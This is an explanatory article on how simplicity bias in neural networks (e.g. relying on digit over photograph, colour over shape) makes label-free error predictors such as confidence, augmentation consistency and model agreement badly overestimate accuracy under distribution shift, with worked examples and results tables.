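# How simplicity bias can degrade the accuracy of generalisation error predictors

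## Predicting a model's error without labels, and why networks prefer simple features

A generalisation error predictor estimates how often a trained machine-learning model gives wrong answers on new data when the right answers are not yet available. These models are mostly classifiers, which are programs, usually neural networks, that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. The correct class of an input is its label. An operator without labels can't measure a classifier's accuracy by counting its correct answers, and has to infer it from how the model behaves. This inference can go wrong if the network has come to rely on an easy clue that no longer works in the new data.

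Labels often come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists some commercial cases. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation or a chargeback, a subscription service counts a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity, and a lender waits months to see whether a borrower defaults. Until the labels arrive, engineers watch the inputs for drift, which is a poor substitute for labels. A failed database join can empty a whole group of columns and hardly affect the model, while a short delay in updating another column can do serious damage.

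Medicine has the same difficulty. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, by Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, starts from the example of a hospital that needs to know how well an X-ray classifier developed elsewhere will do on its own patients. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring of radiology software still relies largely on manual and ad hoc checks, many of which need labels. Where software reports X-rays on its own, even the usual audits of discrepancies are impossible, because no radiologist has read the film. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the films that the software has passed as normal. This works, but it again requires labels.

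A trustworthy estimate of a model's error from unlabelled data would let an operator keep using the model where it does well, and withdraw it or pair it with a person where it does badly. It would also help them choose among several models for an unfamiliar setting (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *ODP-Bench*).

### The parts of an error predictor

The usual set-up has two distributions, or populations of inputs with their labels: the source, which supplied the training data, and the target, which is new. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, assume that the operator has the model, some labelled source data held out from training, and unlabelled target data. The task is to estimate what share of the target inputs the model gets right, without changing the model.

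Garg and colleagues proved that no method can predict a model's error without labels under every kind of shift, because the relation between inputs and labels may change. If customers who rarely log in used to cancel but now stay, the model's accuracy can fall while the login records look exactly as before. Every error predictor therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, stated or not.

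*On the Efficacy of Generalization Error Prediction Scoring Functions* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) divides an error predictor into a scoring function and a mechanism. The scoring function gives each input a score that should be high when the model's answer is likely to be right. The mechanism turns these scores into one error estimate for the whole dataset.

The division between score and mechanism matters because an elaborate mechanism can produce good estimates even when the score is weak. Guillory and colleagues, for instance, fit a regression that converts a measure of shift into a change in accuracy, which requires several shifted datasets with known labels. Those labels also provide information about how accuracy behaves under shift, so if the estimate is good, it is hard to tell how much the score contributed. Trivedi and colleagues therefore use one simple mechanism throughout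 and vary only the score.

Some methods omit the final step and return only a score that should rise and fall with accuracy. An operator can use these scores to rank models, but cannot work out from them that the model in service is now right 70% of the time.

### Three scoring functions

A classifier normally gives every class $c$ a probability $p_c(x)$ for the input $x$, and its answer $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class with the largest. The confidence score is that largest probability:

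$$S_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

A photograph to which the model assigns 0.91 for "swan" and 0.09 for "bear" has a confidence score of 0.91. Predicting accuracy from these scores assumes that the model is less confident when it is wrong. The strict form of this assumption is calibration, which means that among all inputs with confidence $p$, the model is right on a fraction $p$. Guillory and colleagues note that a perfectly calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so averaging the scores would be enough to predict accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, and a network calibrated on the source may not stay calibrated on the target. Guillory and colleagues therefore measure how much average confidence drops from source to target and subtract that drop from the source accuracy, which removes any overconfidence that is the same in both.

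Augmentation consistency ignores the probabilities and looks at how stable the answer is. The operator makes $k$ altered copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_k$ of an input, for example by cropping or rotating a photograph, and counts how many get the same answer as the original:

$$S_{\text{aug}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x'_j) = \hat{y}(x)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The idea comes from Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, and later work also calls it neighbourhood invariance. Their original version instead uses the share of copies that fall into the copies' most common class. Suppose the model classifies a photograph as a swan, then classifies three of ten copies as swans and the other seven as bears. The formula above gives 0.3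 and the original version gives 0.7. For most inputs the two values will be the same.

The score assumes that correctly classified inputs lie well inside the region the model assigns to a class, and that misclassified inputs lie near the edge of one, where a small alteration can change the model's answer. It also assumes that the alterations resemble the changes that matter in the target. An advantage is that the operator needs only the model's answers, not access to its internals.

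Model agreement brings in other networks. The operator trains $m$ further models on the same task, typically with the same data and a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The score is the share of them that give the same answer as the model under judgement, $\hat{y}_0$:

$$S_{\text{agr}}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i(x) = \hat{y}_0(x)\right]$$

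(The formula that Trivedi and colleagues print sums $r$ terms and divides by $r-1$. Dividing by the number of terms keeps the score between 0 and 1.)

Agreement between models is evidence that they are correct if they tend to make different mistakes. The reasoning is that each input has one right answer but many wrong ones, so models are more likely to agree when they are right. If two models each get 6% of inputs wrong, they never disagree if they make exactly the same mistakes, and they disagree on 12% of inputs if they are never wrong on the same one. Disagreement can therefore range from zero to twice the error rate. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, on average over training runs, if the runs are collectively calibrated. Roughly, this means that when 70% of the runs choose a class,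 that class is right 70% of the time. This condition is not guaranteed to hold on the target data.

### From scores to an estimate

The threshold predictor is the simplest mechanism in wide use. The operator looks for a cut-off $t$ such that the share of labelled source inputs scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs, then reports the share of target inputs that score above the same $t$:

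$$\Pr_{\text{source}}\left[S(x) > t\right] = \text{source accuracy}, \qquad \text{estimate} = \Pr_{\text{target}}\left[S(x) > t\right]$$

Say the model classifies 940 of 1,000 labelled source images correctly. The operator sets the cut-off so that 940 of the 1,000 scores exceed it. On 1,000 unlabelled target images, only 700 scores exceed it, so the estimated accuracy is 70% and the estimated error rate is 30%. When the score is confidence, Garg and colleagues call this method Average Thresholded Confidence. With augmentation consistency or model agreement as the score, many images tie, so there may be no cut-off that exactly 940 scores exceed. Ten altered copies, for example, allow only eleven different scores. The operator then uses the cut-off that gives the number closest to 940.

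If labels later show that the true accuracy on the target was 62%, the estimate was 8 points off. Researchers summarise such gaps as the estimation error, or mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\hat{a}_i - a_i\right|$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is the estimated and $a_i$ the true accuracy in the $i$-th of $n$ tests. The tests may be repeated training runs, different target datasets or both. Because the gaps are absolute, an estimate 8 points too high and another 8 points too low do not cancel. They also count the same, although only the first would keep a failing model in service.

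The threshold predictor does not need the 940 images above the cut-off to be the 940 that the model got right. Perhaps 25 of them are confident mistakes, in which case 25 correct answers must lie below the cut-off, and the two groups offset each other. The bookkeeping holds for any dataset and any score:

$$\text{estimate} - \text{true accuracy} = \text{share wrong and above } t \;-\; \text{share right and below } t$$

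The right-hand side is zero on the source because the operator chose $t$ to make it so. It stays zero on the target only if the two groups still match. A shift that makes the model unsure of answers it still gets right will push the estimate too low. A shift that produces mistakes with high scores will push it too high, and a network that relies on a single simple feature might be expected to make such mistakes.

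### Swans, bears and simple features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. It could use shape, which separates the animals almost perfectly but requires a complex rule. It could also use only colour and label anything white a swan, which would be correct for nearly everything except polar bears.

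A feature is a property of an input that helps to predict its label, such as colour or shape here. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by its decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with one answer from inputs with the other. A feature is simpler if the boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy that the feature allows. Whiteness needs only one, a threshold on a scale from dark to light, while the outline of an animal seen from any angle needs a great many. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones.

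Why would training favour colour? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

$$L + N \cdot D$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, $N$ the number of training examples, and $D$ the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits and loses 0.2 bits per photograph, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and loses nothing. Colour is then the cheaper rule up to 4,500 photographs, and shape beyond that. But if the training set happens to contain no polar bears, the colour rule loses nothing either, and no quantity of further photographs of the same kind will ever make shape worth its price.

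This is an idealisation, since a network does not actually make such a calculation. A more mechanical explanation is based on training, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each reducing its error a little. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove for a small network and an artificial task that training learns the simple feature first, and that the growth of this feature then hinders learning of the complex one.

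The bias is often useful. A large network could fit its training data in many ways, most of which would fail on other data, and a preference for simple rules makes it more likely to learn ones that hold for further data from the same source. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) makes this point and adds that the preference becomes harmful on a new distribution if the simplest feature is irrelevant to the task. Its example is a network that learns to find keyboards by looking for monitors, because the two nearly always appear together in its training photographs.

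The link between monitors and keyboards is a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. The link between whiteness and swans is another, since it depends on which bears are in the training photographs. An input whose simple feature points to the wrong label, like a polar bear, is a conflicting example. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines these as inputs that a rule based only on the spurious feature would misclassify. It also reports that a spurious correlation does harm only when its feature is easier to learn than the intended one. For example, a network trained to name an animal's colour would probably suffer little if most white animals in its training data were swans, because colour is easier to learn than species.

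Suppose a swan-and-bear classifier that has learned only colour is used in the Arctic. The target data are 1,000 unlabelled photographs, 600 of swans and 400 of polar bears. The classifier labels every photograph "swan", so its true accuracy is 60%. There is no reason for its confidence to drop on the bears, because it uses only colour and they are white too. Cropped and rotated copies of a polar bear are also white, so augmentation consistency may stay high as well. Altering the colours would expose the problem, but the operator would have to suspect colour already to choose that test. Other networks trained on the same photographs have probably learned the same rule, in which case they agree with the classifier. If 940 of the 1,000 scores exceed the cut-off, as they did on the source data, the estimated accuracy is 94%, which is 34 percentage points too high.

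Unlike the login records, which look the same while customers change their habits, the polar bear photographs contain evidence of the failure that is missing from the classifier's scores. A person leafing through them would see at once that the classifier was wrong, because polar bears look like bears. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness of existing predictors to their dependence on the outputs of the model being evaluated. They include agreement methods in this criticism, which is fair to the extent that the additional networks share the first one's training data and therefore its blind spots.

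The Arctic case is extreme because the network has learned nothing about shape. A network that had learned a little about shape would be less confident about some of the bears, and its copies might disagree about them. When a model's errors come from the same feature that makes it confident, the effect on the estimate depends on how much trained networks learn about the complex feature, and on whether a given score detects what they have learned.

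## Networks that ignore every feature but the simplest

It is hard to measure how much a network has learned about shape using photographs of swans and bears, because an experimenter can't change an animal's shape without also changing its colour or background. Shah and colleagues therefore built datasets in which each feature is a separate component of the input, so they could scramble one feature and keep the others intact.

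### Slabs, digits and vehicles

The synthetic datasets have two classes, positive and negative. Each input is a list of numbers, usually 50, and each number is one feature. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive inputs and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one cut at zero separates the classes. A slab feature also separates them perfectly, but the classes alternate in bands, or slabs, along its line, so it needs more cuts. Each cut is one linear piece of the boundary, and counting these pieces gives a complexity of 1 for a linear feature, 4 for a 5-slab feature and 6 for a 7-slab feature.

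One dataset combines one linear feature with 49 5-slab features. Another combines one 5-slab feature with 49 7-slab features, which tests whether networks favour the simplest available feature or only linear ones. Before training, a random rotation mixes the 50 numbers, so no input carries only one feature.

The image dataset is built the same way. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST in one half and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 in the other. Images in one class pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck. The training set has 50,000 of these images. Shah and colleagues did not count linear pieces for images, so the digit is the simple feature only by analogy with the slabs. The digit also predicts the class slightly better than the photograph does. Digits allow 100% accuracy, while GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reached 95.4% using the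 photographs alone.

### Shuffling one feature at a time

The randomisation test shows which features a trained network depends on. The experimenter replaces the chosen feature's value in each test input with its value from another input, drawn at random. The new values are still realistic but are no longer related to the label. The experimenter then compares the network's accuracy and outputs before and after the replacement.

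Besides accuracy, Shah and colleagues compare the AUC and the distribution of the logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. In their paper, the AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 when the network ranks every positive input above every negative one, and about 0.5 when the ranking is random and the classes are of equal size. If shuffling a feature leaves the accuracy, the AUC and the logit distribution unchanged, the network is not using that feature.

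| Dataset | Networks | AUC with the simple feature shuffled | AUC with all complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, 49 5-slab features | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab feature, 49 7-slab features | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and photograph | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

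Shuffling the simple feature reduced every network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference to the ranking and left the distribution of the logits essentially unchanged. The logits of the two classes moved no closer together, so the networks were no less confident. The result was the same when Shah and colleagues trained a wide network on one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

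The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the synthetic data, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. When the simple feature was present, networks ignored the complex ones across four activation functions, three optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), several strengths of regularisation, and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. The same thing happened with other pairs of digits and photographs.

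The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive than the others. In a further experiment, the linear feature carried no information about the label in 10% of the inputs, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while a rule based on any of the 49 7-slab features could still be right every time. Shah and colleagues tried six network sizes, with 180 combinations of training settings for each. The best networks scored 94–95% on test data, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. Their accuracy on the training data was 98% or more, so they had memorised many of the examples with an uninformative linear feature without learning to use a slab feature.

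This can be reconciled with the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which enough data justifies the better feature's longer description, if that description is long enough. The linear rule needs one bit for each uninformative example, which averages 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. If a 7-slab rule takes over 4,000 bits more to write down than a linear one, the linear rule still gives the shorter total description.

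### What the outputs cannot register

Write an input as a pair $(s, c)$, its simple feature and its complex one, and let $f$ be the network's raw outputs. If $f$ does not depend on $c$, neither does any score $S$ that is computed from $f$:

$$f(s, c) = f(s, c') \;\text{ for all } c, c' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S(s, c) = S(s, c')$$

A zero above a truck then gets exactly the same score as the same zero above a car, whether the score is the confidence or any other function of the network's outputs.

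Suppose the target data come from the randomisation test, in which the digits in the digit-and-photograph images are shuffled and the photograph still gives the right label. The network's accuracy is then about 50%. Shah and colleagues found that its logits take the same values as before but are distributed randomly between the two classes. As many scores exceed the cut-off as before, so a threshold predictor still estimates the accuracy at nearly 100%, the same as on the source data. In the previous section's terms, half of all inputs are misclassified and score above the cut-off, and hardly any are classified correctly and score below it.

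Shah and colleagues argue that a network should be highly confident only when all predictive features agree, but that under extreme simplicity bias it stays confident even when several complex features contradict the simple one. They warn that methods that use a model's outputs to detect a shift in the data may fail for the same reason. They did not test an error predictor, but researchers later did so with a ten-class version of these images.

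Small differences may matter for a threshold predictor even when the logits are "essentially" unchanged. When a network is right on nearly every source input, most of its scores are near the maximum, and the cut-off can lie very close to them. A small but consistent drop in the scores of conflicting examples could then push many of them below the cut-off. An AUC of 1.00 and two overlapping distributions don't rule out such a drop, but they do limit its size, because shuffling the photographs turns about half of the test images into conflicting examples, and the comparison includes the logits of those images.

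Augmentation consistency inherits the problem, since the photograph has no influence on whether the answer survives a crop or a rotation.

Model agreement could still predict error if separately trained networks relied on different features. Shah and colleagues tested this indirectly by combining the predictions of independently trained networks in plain ensembles. On data with only 5-slab features, all equally simple, networks with different starting weights learned different features. Single networks were right about 75% of the time, and ensembles of five and ten improved on this by roughly 15% and 20%. On data with 7-slab features and a linear feature that was uninformative for half of the inputs, every network relied on the linear feature and again had 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten stayed at 75% because their members made the same mistakes.

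Agreement between such networks can therefore reveal a conflict between two equally simple features, but is unlikely to reveal one between a simple feature and a complex feature. It might work better with ensembles whose members are trained to differ from one another, which are a separate remedy. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, did not help either. On the slab data, networks trained this way combined several simple features but still used none of the complex ones.

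These results all concern the outputs of normally trained networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same digit-and-photograph images and reports that keeping the top-ranked spectral components, roughly the directions in which the weights act most strongly, yields networks that use the photograph. So even on this dataset, a network need not ignore the photograph completely. This does not help an operator who has to judge a network already in service from its outputs.

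### A measure of the boundary itself

Some researchers try to judge how well a network will generalise by examining its decision boundary, expecting simple boundaries to generalise better than convoluted ones. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) propose such a measure based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian's leading eigenvectors are the directions in which changing the weights raises the loss most steeply, and they found that each of these directions corresponds to a section of the decision boundary. Their measure is the share of eigenvectors that align noticeably with the gradients of the training examples, and a low value indicates a simple boundary.

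The measure works when a network that generalises poorly has a complicated decision boundary. On a dataset of three clusters, it averaged 0.055 for normally trained networks and 0.156 for networks that started from weights fitted to random labels, which is known to make networks generalise poorly.

Simplicity bias reverses the premise, because the network with the simplest boundary is now the worse one. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested this on a checkerboard of clusters with one linear feature and one slab-like feature, modelled on the data of Shah and colleagues. Normal training gave an almost straight boundary that ran close to the data. To get a better network, they first trained on a version with the clusters closer together along one feature, then continued on the original checkerboard. The resulting boundary bent around the clusters and had a larger margin, or distance from them.

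Both networks classified all the training data correctly. The measure was 0.046 ± 0.005 for the narrow-margin network and 0.043 ± 0.001 for the wide-margin one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. However, an estimate of the margin, which the paper derives from the same eigenvectors, distinguished the two networks.

The measure worked as defined, since both boundaries are simple. The mistake was to infer from a simple boundary that the network was good. The measure also uses only training data, so it could not vary with the target dataset, as an error predictor must.

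### Why training stops at the simple feature

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a small network. Its data have $d$ coordinates. The first equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and is the linear feature. The second is a 3-slab feature: it is 0 for negative inputs, and for positive ones it is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The rest is noise. The network has one hidden layer of $k$ units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and outputs zero if the sum is negative. After training, with high probability, almost no test errors remain, and the weights of hidden unit $j$ on the linear and the slab feature satisfy

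$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

The weight on the linear feature is at least about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger, and the weight on the slab feature has hardly moved from its tiny starting value.

At each step of training, every example that activates a hidden unit pushes the unit's weights. These examples all push the weight on the linear feature in the same direction, because that feature always has the sign of the label. On the slab feature's weight, positive examples with the value $+1$ push one way, those with $-1$ push the other way, and negative examples do not push at all because their value is 0. The opposing pushes almost cancel unless the unit already responds more to one group of positive examples than to the other, which would require its slab weight to be large already.

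The slab weight can thus grow only in proportion to its own small size. By the time the linear feature fits all the examples, the bound on the slab weight has risen by at most a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). The loss is then close to zero, so little remains to drive further learning.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, showed that the result does not depend on this special dataset. They assume that the features are independent given the label, that exactly one feature (the linear one) separates the classes with a single cut, and that at least one other could separate them with several. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer then learns to depend only on the linear feature, however many complex ones there are. It ignores the other features completely, whereas the network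 in Shah and colleagues' theorem keeps a small weight on the slab feature.

Morwani and colleagues also give a definition that does not require naming the features beforehand. By this definition, a network is biased if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, even though a second network could classify accurately from the remaining directions. They report this pattern for Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs, and for Waterbirds, in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. This is some evidence that the phenomenon extends beyond artificial pairings, but it is weaker evidence than the total neglect in the slab experiments, because a few directions can contain more than one feature.

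### When the bias is extreme and when it is partial

In the theorems so far, the simple feature predicts every training label correctly. Several later papers change the data or the training procedure and find that the bias varies in strength.

The strength of the bias depends partly on how long the network is trained. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) studies networks with very small starting weights on data that is not linearly separable. Early in training, the units that matter line up along a few directions, and the number of directions depends on the data, not the network's width. For one family of datasets, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the bias grows stronger late in training, as the loss approaches zero. They infer that features from the middle of training should be more useful on new data, and experiments with paired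 digits and photographs supported this. Shah and colleagues trained their networks until the loss was below 0.01 or for as many as 500 passes through the data, which may have contributed to their clear-cut results.

A network's initial weights also affect which features it uses. Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7-slab features alone, then continued training on data that also contained a linear feature. The network learned to use the linear feature but still relied partly on the slabs. When they started the second stage from an equal mix of the trained weights and random ones, the final network did not rely on the slabs at all. A network that has already learned complex features from other data may therefore continue to rely on them in part.

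The extreme bias may also depend on the optimiser, although all three that Shah and colleagues compared (SGD, Adam and RMSProp) produced it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines a newer optimiser, Muon, through an idealised form called spectral descent. In a simplified network without activation functions, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the task one after another, strongest first, while spectral descent learns them all at the same speed. This does not show that Muon would remove the bias. The paper notes that learning components in sequence can be useful, and cites work suggesting that faster learning may increase reliance on spurious features.

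The theorems cover only shallow networks, but the bias also occurs in other architectures and outside image classification. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their bias towards simple rules is so strong that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn.

Conflicting examples in the training data are the most direct corrective, since a network that relies on the simple feature gets them wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of conflicting examples, $\lambda$, shrinks towards zero quickly enough as the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary inputs and to 0% on conflicting ones. They also prove that the margin, which is the raw output multiplied by the true label, has about the same size in both groups but the opposite sign. So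 the network is as confident about the conflicting examples, all of which it gets wrong, as about the ordinary ones.

In simulations with a large enough constant share of conflicting examples, however, some hidden units eventually learned the complex feature while others kept the simple one, and the network came to classify both groups correctly. The share needed depends on the setting. In one run with 100 dimensions and 10% conflicting examples, the complex feature remained heavily suppressed.

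LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised case with a single hidden unit, in which the complex feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.40 for a share of 10% and 0.09 for 1%, so having a tenth as many conflicting examples slows the growth about fourfold. Until the complex feature has grown, the size of the output settles at $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which corresponds to a confidence of $1-\lambda$. With 10% conflicting examples, the network would be 90% confident about every input and correct on 90% of source inputs, so it would be perfectly calibrated. On a target where half the inputs conflict, it would still be 90% confident but correct only half the time.

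A related condition concerns speed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network at first learns the spurious feature faster if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ reflects how often the spurious feature matches the label. If it matches in 95% of examples, it need be only about 11% stronger than the intended feature to be learned first.

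The amount of training data affects which feature a network relies on. Marty and colleagues tested their compression account on coloured handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. Colour is a simple but unreliable clue, while the shape of the digit determines the label. They trained networks on datasets of increasing size and recorded when reliance on shape overtook reliance on colour. The switch came with less data when colour was less reliable. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

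Their experiments also include a complex spurious feature, a small watermark on each image that helped to predict the label, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. With moderate amounts of data the networks relied on the digit's shape. With more data they came to rely on the watermarks, which would not predict the label in a new setting. Shah and colleagues had conjectured that spurious features are simple, but this one was complex, and simplicity bias kept the networks from relying on it when they had only moderate amounts of data.

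In the compression account the switch is abrupt, because the rule that compresses the data best at any moment uses only one feature. Real networks switched gradually and used both features around the switching point. The argument from invariance does not apply to such networks. When the two features conflict in an example, they favour different outputs, and the network's confidence may fall.

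## Three scoring functions tested on paired digits and photographs

A network that has learned a little about photographs may be less confident when a photograph contradicts the digit paired with it. Trivedi and colleagues measured whether the scores of such images fall far enough for a threshold predictor to give the right estimate. Their study also appeared in the ICASSP proceedings as *A Closer Look At Scoring Functions And Generalization Prediction*.

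The images resemble the two-class images of Shah and colleagues but have ten classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animal and vehicle photographs, and MNIST has ten digits, so each class of photograph has its own digit. Birds are paired with 2, for example, and cars with 1. The label is always the class of the photograph.

Trivedi and colleagues made three training sets, in which 95%, 99% or 100% of the photographs are paired with the digit for their class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so the first set contains about 2,500 conflicting examples, the second about 500 and the third none.

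The network was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet photographs with MoCo-V2. This method needs no labels. It trains a network to produce similar internal representations for altered copies of the same photograph and different representations for different photographs. Trivedi and colleagues then fine-tuned the network by training all its weights on the paired images. They used 20 passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.001, which sets the size of each training step, and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. The pretraining gave the photographs an advantage over the digits. In the slab experiments, a network that had first learned complex features on their own sometimes went on using them.

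Two target datasets replace the CIFAR-10 photographs with others from STL10, a separate collection with nearly all the same classes. The digits still match the photographs in the paired target, but in the randomised target they match only by chance, about one time in ten. The two targets differ only in how the digits and photographs are paired.

### The estimation errors

With 100% correlation in training, all three scores gave almost perfect estimates on the paired target and almost worthless ones on the randomised target.

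| Scoring function | Estimation error, paired target | Estimation error, randomised target | Highest accuracy this error allows | Estimate if the true accuracy is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.0005 | 0.7927 | 21% | 89% |
| Augmentation consistency | 0.0028 | 0.8699 | 13% | 97% |
| Model agreement | 0.0007 | 0.8492 | 15% | 95% |

The last two columns follow from the errors by arithmetic. Take the error of 0.8699 for augmentation consistency. No estimated accuracy $\hat{a}$ can exceed 100%, so if the estimate was above the true accuracy $a$,

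$$a = \hat{a} - 0.8699 \le 1 - 0.8699 = 0.1301$$

The model was right at most 13% of the time, while an operator would have seen an estimated accuracy of 87% or more. This assumes the estimate was too high. If it had been too low, the network would have classified at least 87% of the photographs correctly despite the random digits, and so would have had little simplicity bias.

If the networks used only the digit, their accuracy on the randomised target was about 10%, since one digit in ten matches by luck, and they would have got about 900 of every 1,000 images wrong. The prediction errors then imply that 107 of the 1,000 images fell below the cut-off for confidence, 51 for agreement and 30 for augmentation consistency. The cut-off would therefore have flagged at most about 12% of the mistakes for confidence, 6% for agreement and 3% for augmentation consistency. Augmentation consistency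 was 87 points off, while an operator who ignored the target and repeated a source accuracy of 99% would have been 89 points off.

The predictions on the paired target were probably so accurate for the same reason. If a network uses only the digits, new photographs change neither its answers nor its scores, so the cut-off carries over from source to target. An operator might well test an error predictor on one new set of photographs before relying on it. Here, the predictions in that test would have been within 0.3 points of the true value for every score, with no sign of the later failure.

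### A bird with the wrong digit

When a photograph of a bird appears next to a handwritten 1, the digit for cars, a network that relies on the digit predicts "car" instead of the correct answer, "bird".

At 100% correlation, every training image with a 1 showed a car, so training pushed the probability of "car" towards 1.0 whenever that digit appeared. The bird can lower this probability only to the extent that the network still connects photographs with classes. Suppose the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99. The cut-off has to be low enough to accept nearly all source images, including those with badly written digits, which could bring it down to 0.98. The network's answer for the bird image would then be counted as correct.

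The image is also sharp and clean, which may help keep confidence high. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared two ways of making a ResNet-50 less accurate: corrupting the images, and using unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, such as a new breed for a classifier that recognises dogs. At the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 under unfamiliar subtypes. A swapped digit resembles an unfamiliar subtype in that it does no visible damage to the image, although the study did not concern spurious features.

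To measure augmentation consistency, suppose the operator makes ten altered copies of the image containing the bird and its digit. A slight crop or a change of colour leaves the digit 1 legible, so the network predicts "car" for all ten copies and the consistency score is 1. Only a crop that removed the digit would make the network rely on the bird. Pretraining with MoCo-V2 may add to the problem, because it trains a network to treat altered copies of an image alike.

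Model agreement compares the network with others that have learned from the same pairs that a 1 means a car. These networks may even be more alike than networks trained from scratch, because fine-tuned networks usually start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the starting values of a new final layer and the order of the examples. Shah and colleagues found shared mistakes even among networks with entirely different starting weights.

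### How accurate such networks are

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, describe a companion experiment with the same pretrained network, the same three correlations and the same kinds of target. It reports accuracies instead of estimation errors, and it compares four ways of training:

- fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight;
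- a linear probe, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer;
- a linear probe followed by fine-tuning;
- training from scratch, with random starting weights.

| Training | 95%: paired | 95%: randomised | 99%: paired | 99%: randomised | 100%: paired | 100%: randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
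| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| From scratch | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

These figures include the lucky matches. Without them, the fine-tuned network at 100% correlation got about 19% of the conflicting images right, compared with 56% at 95% correlation. The network trained from scratch got about 1% right at 100% correlation, and the linear probe about 75%.

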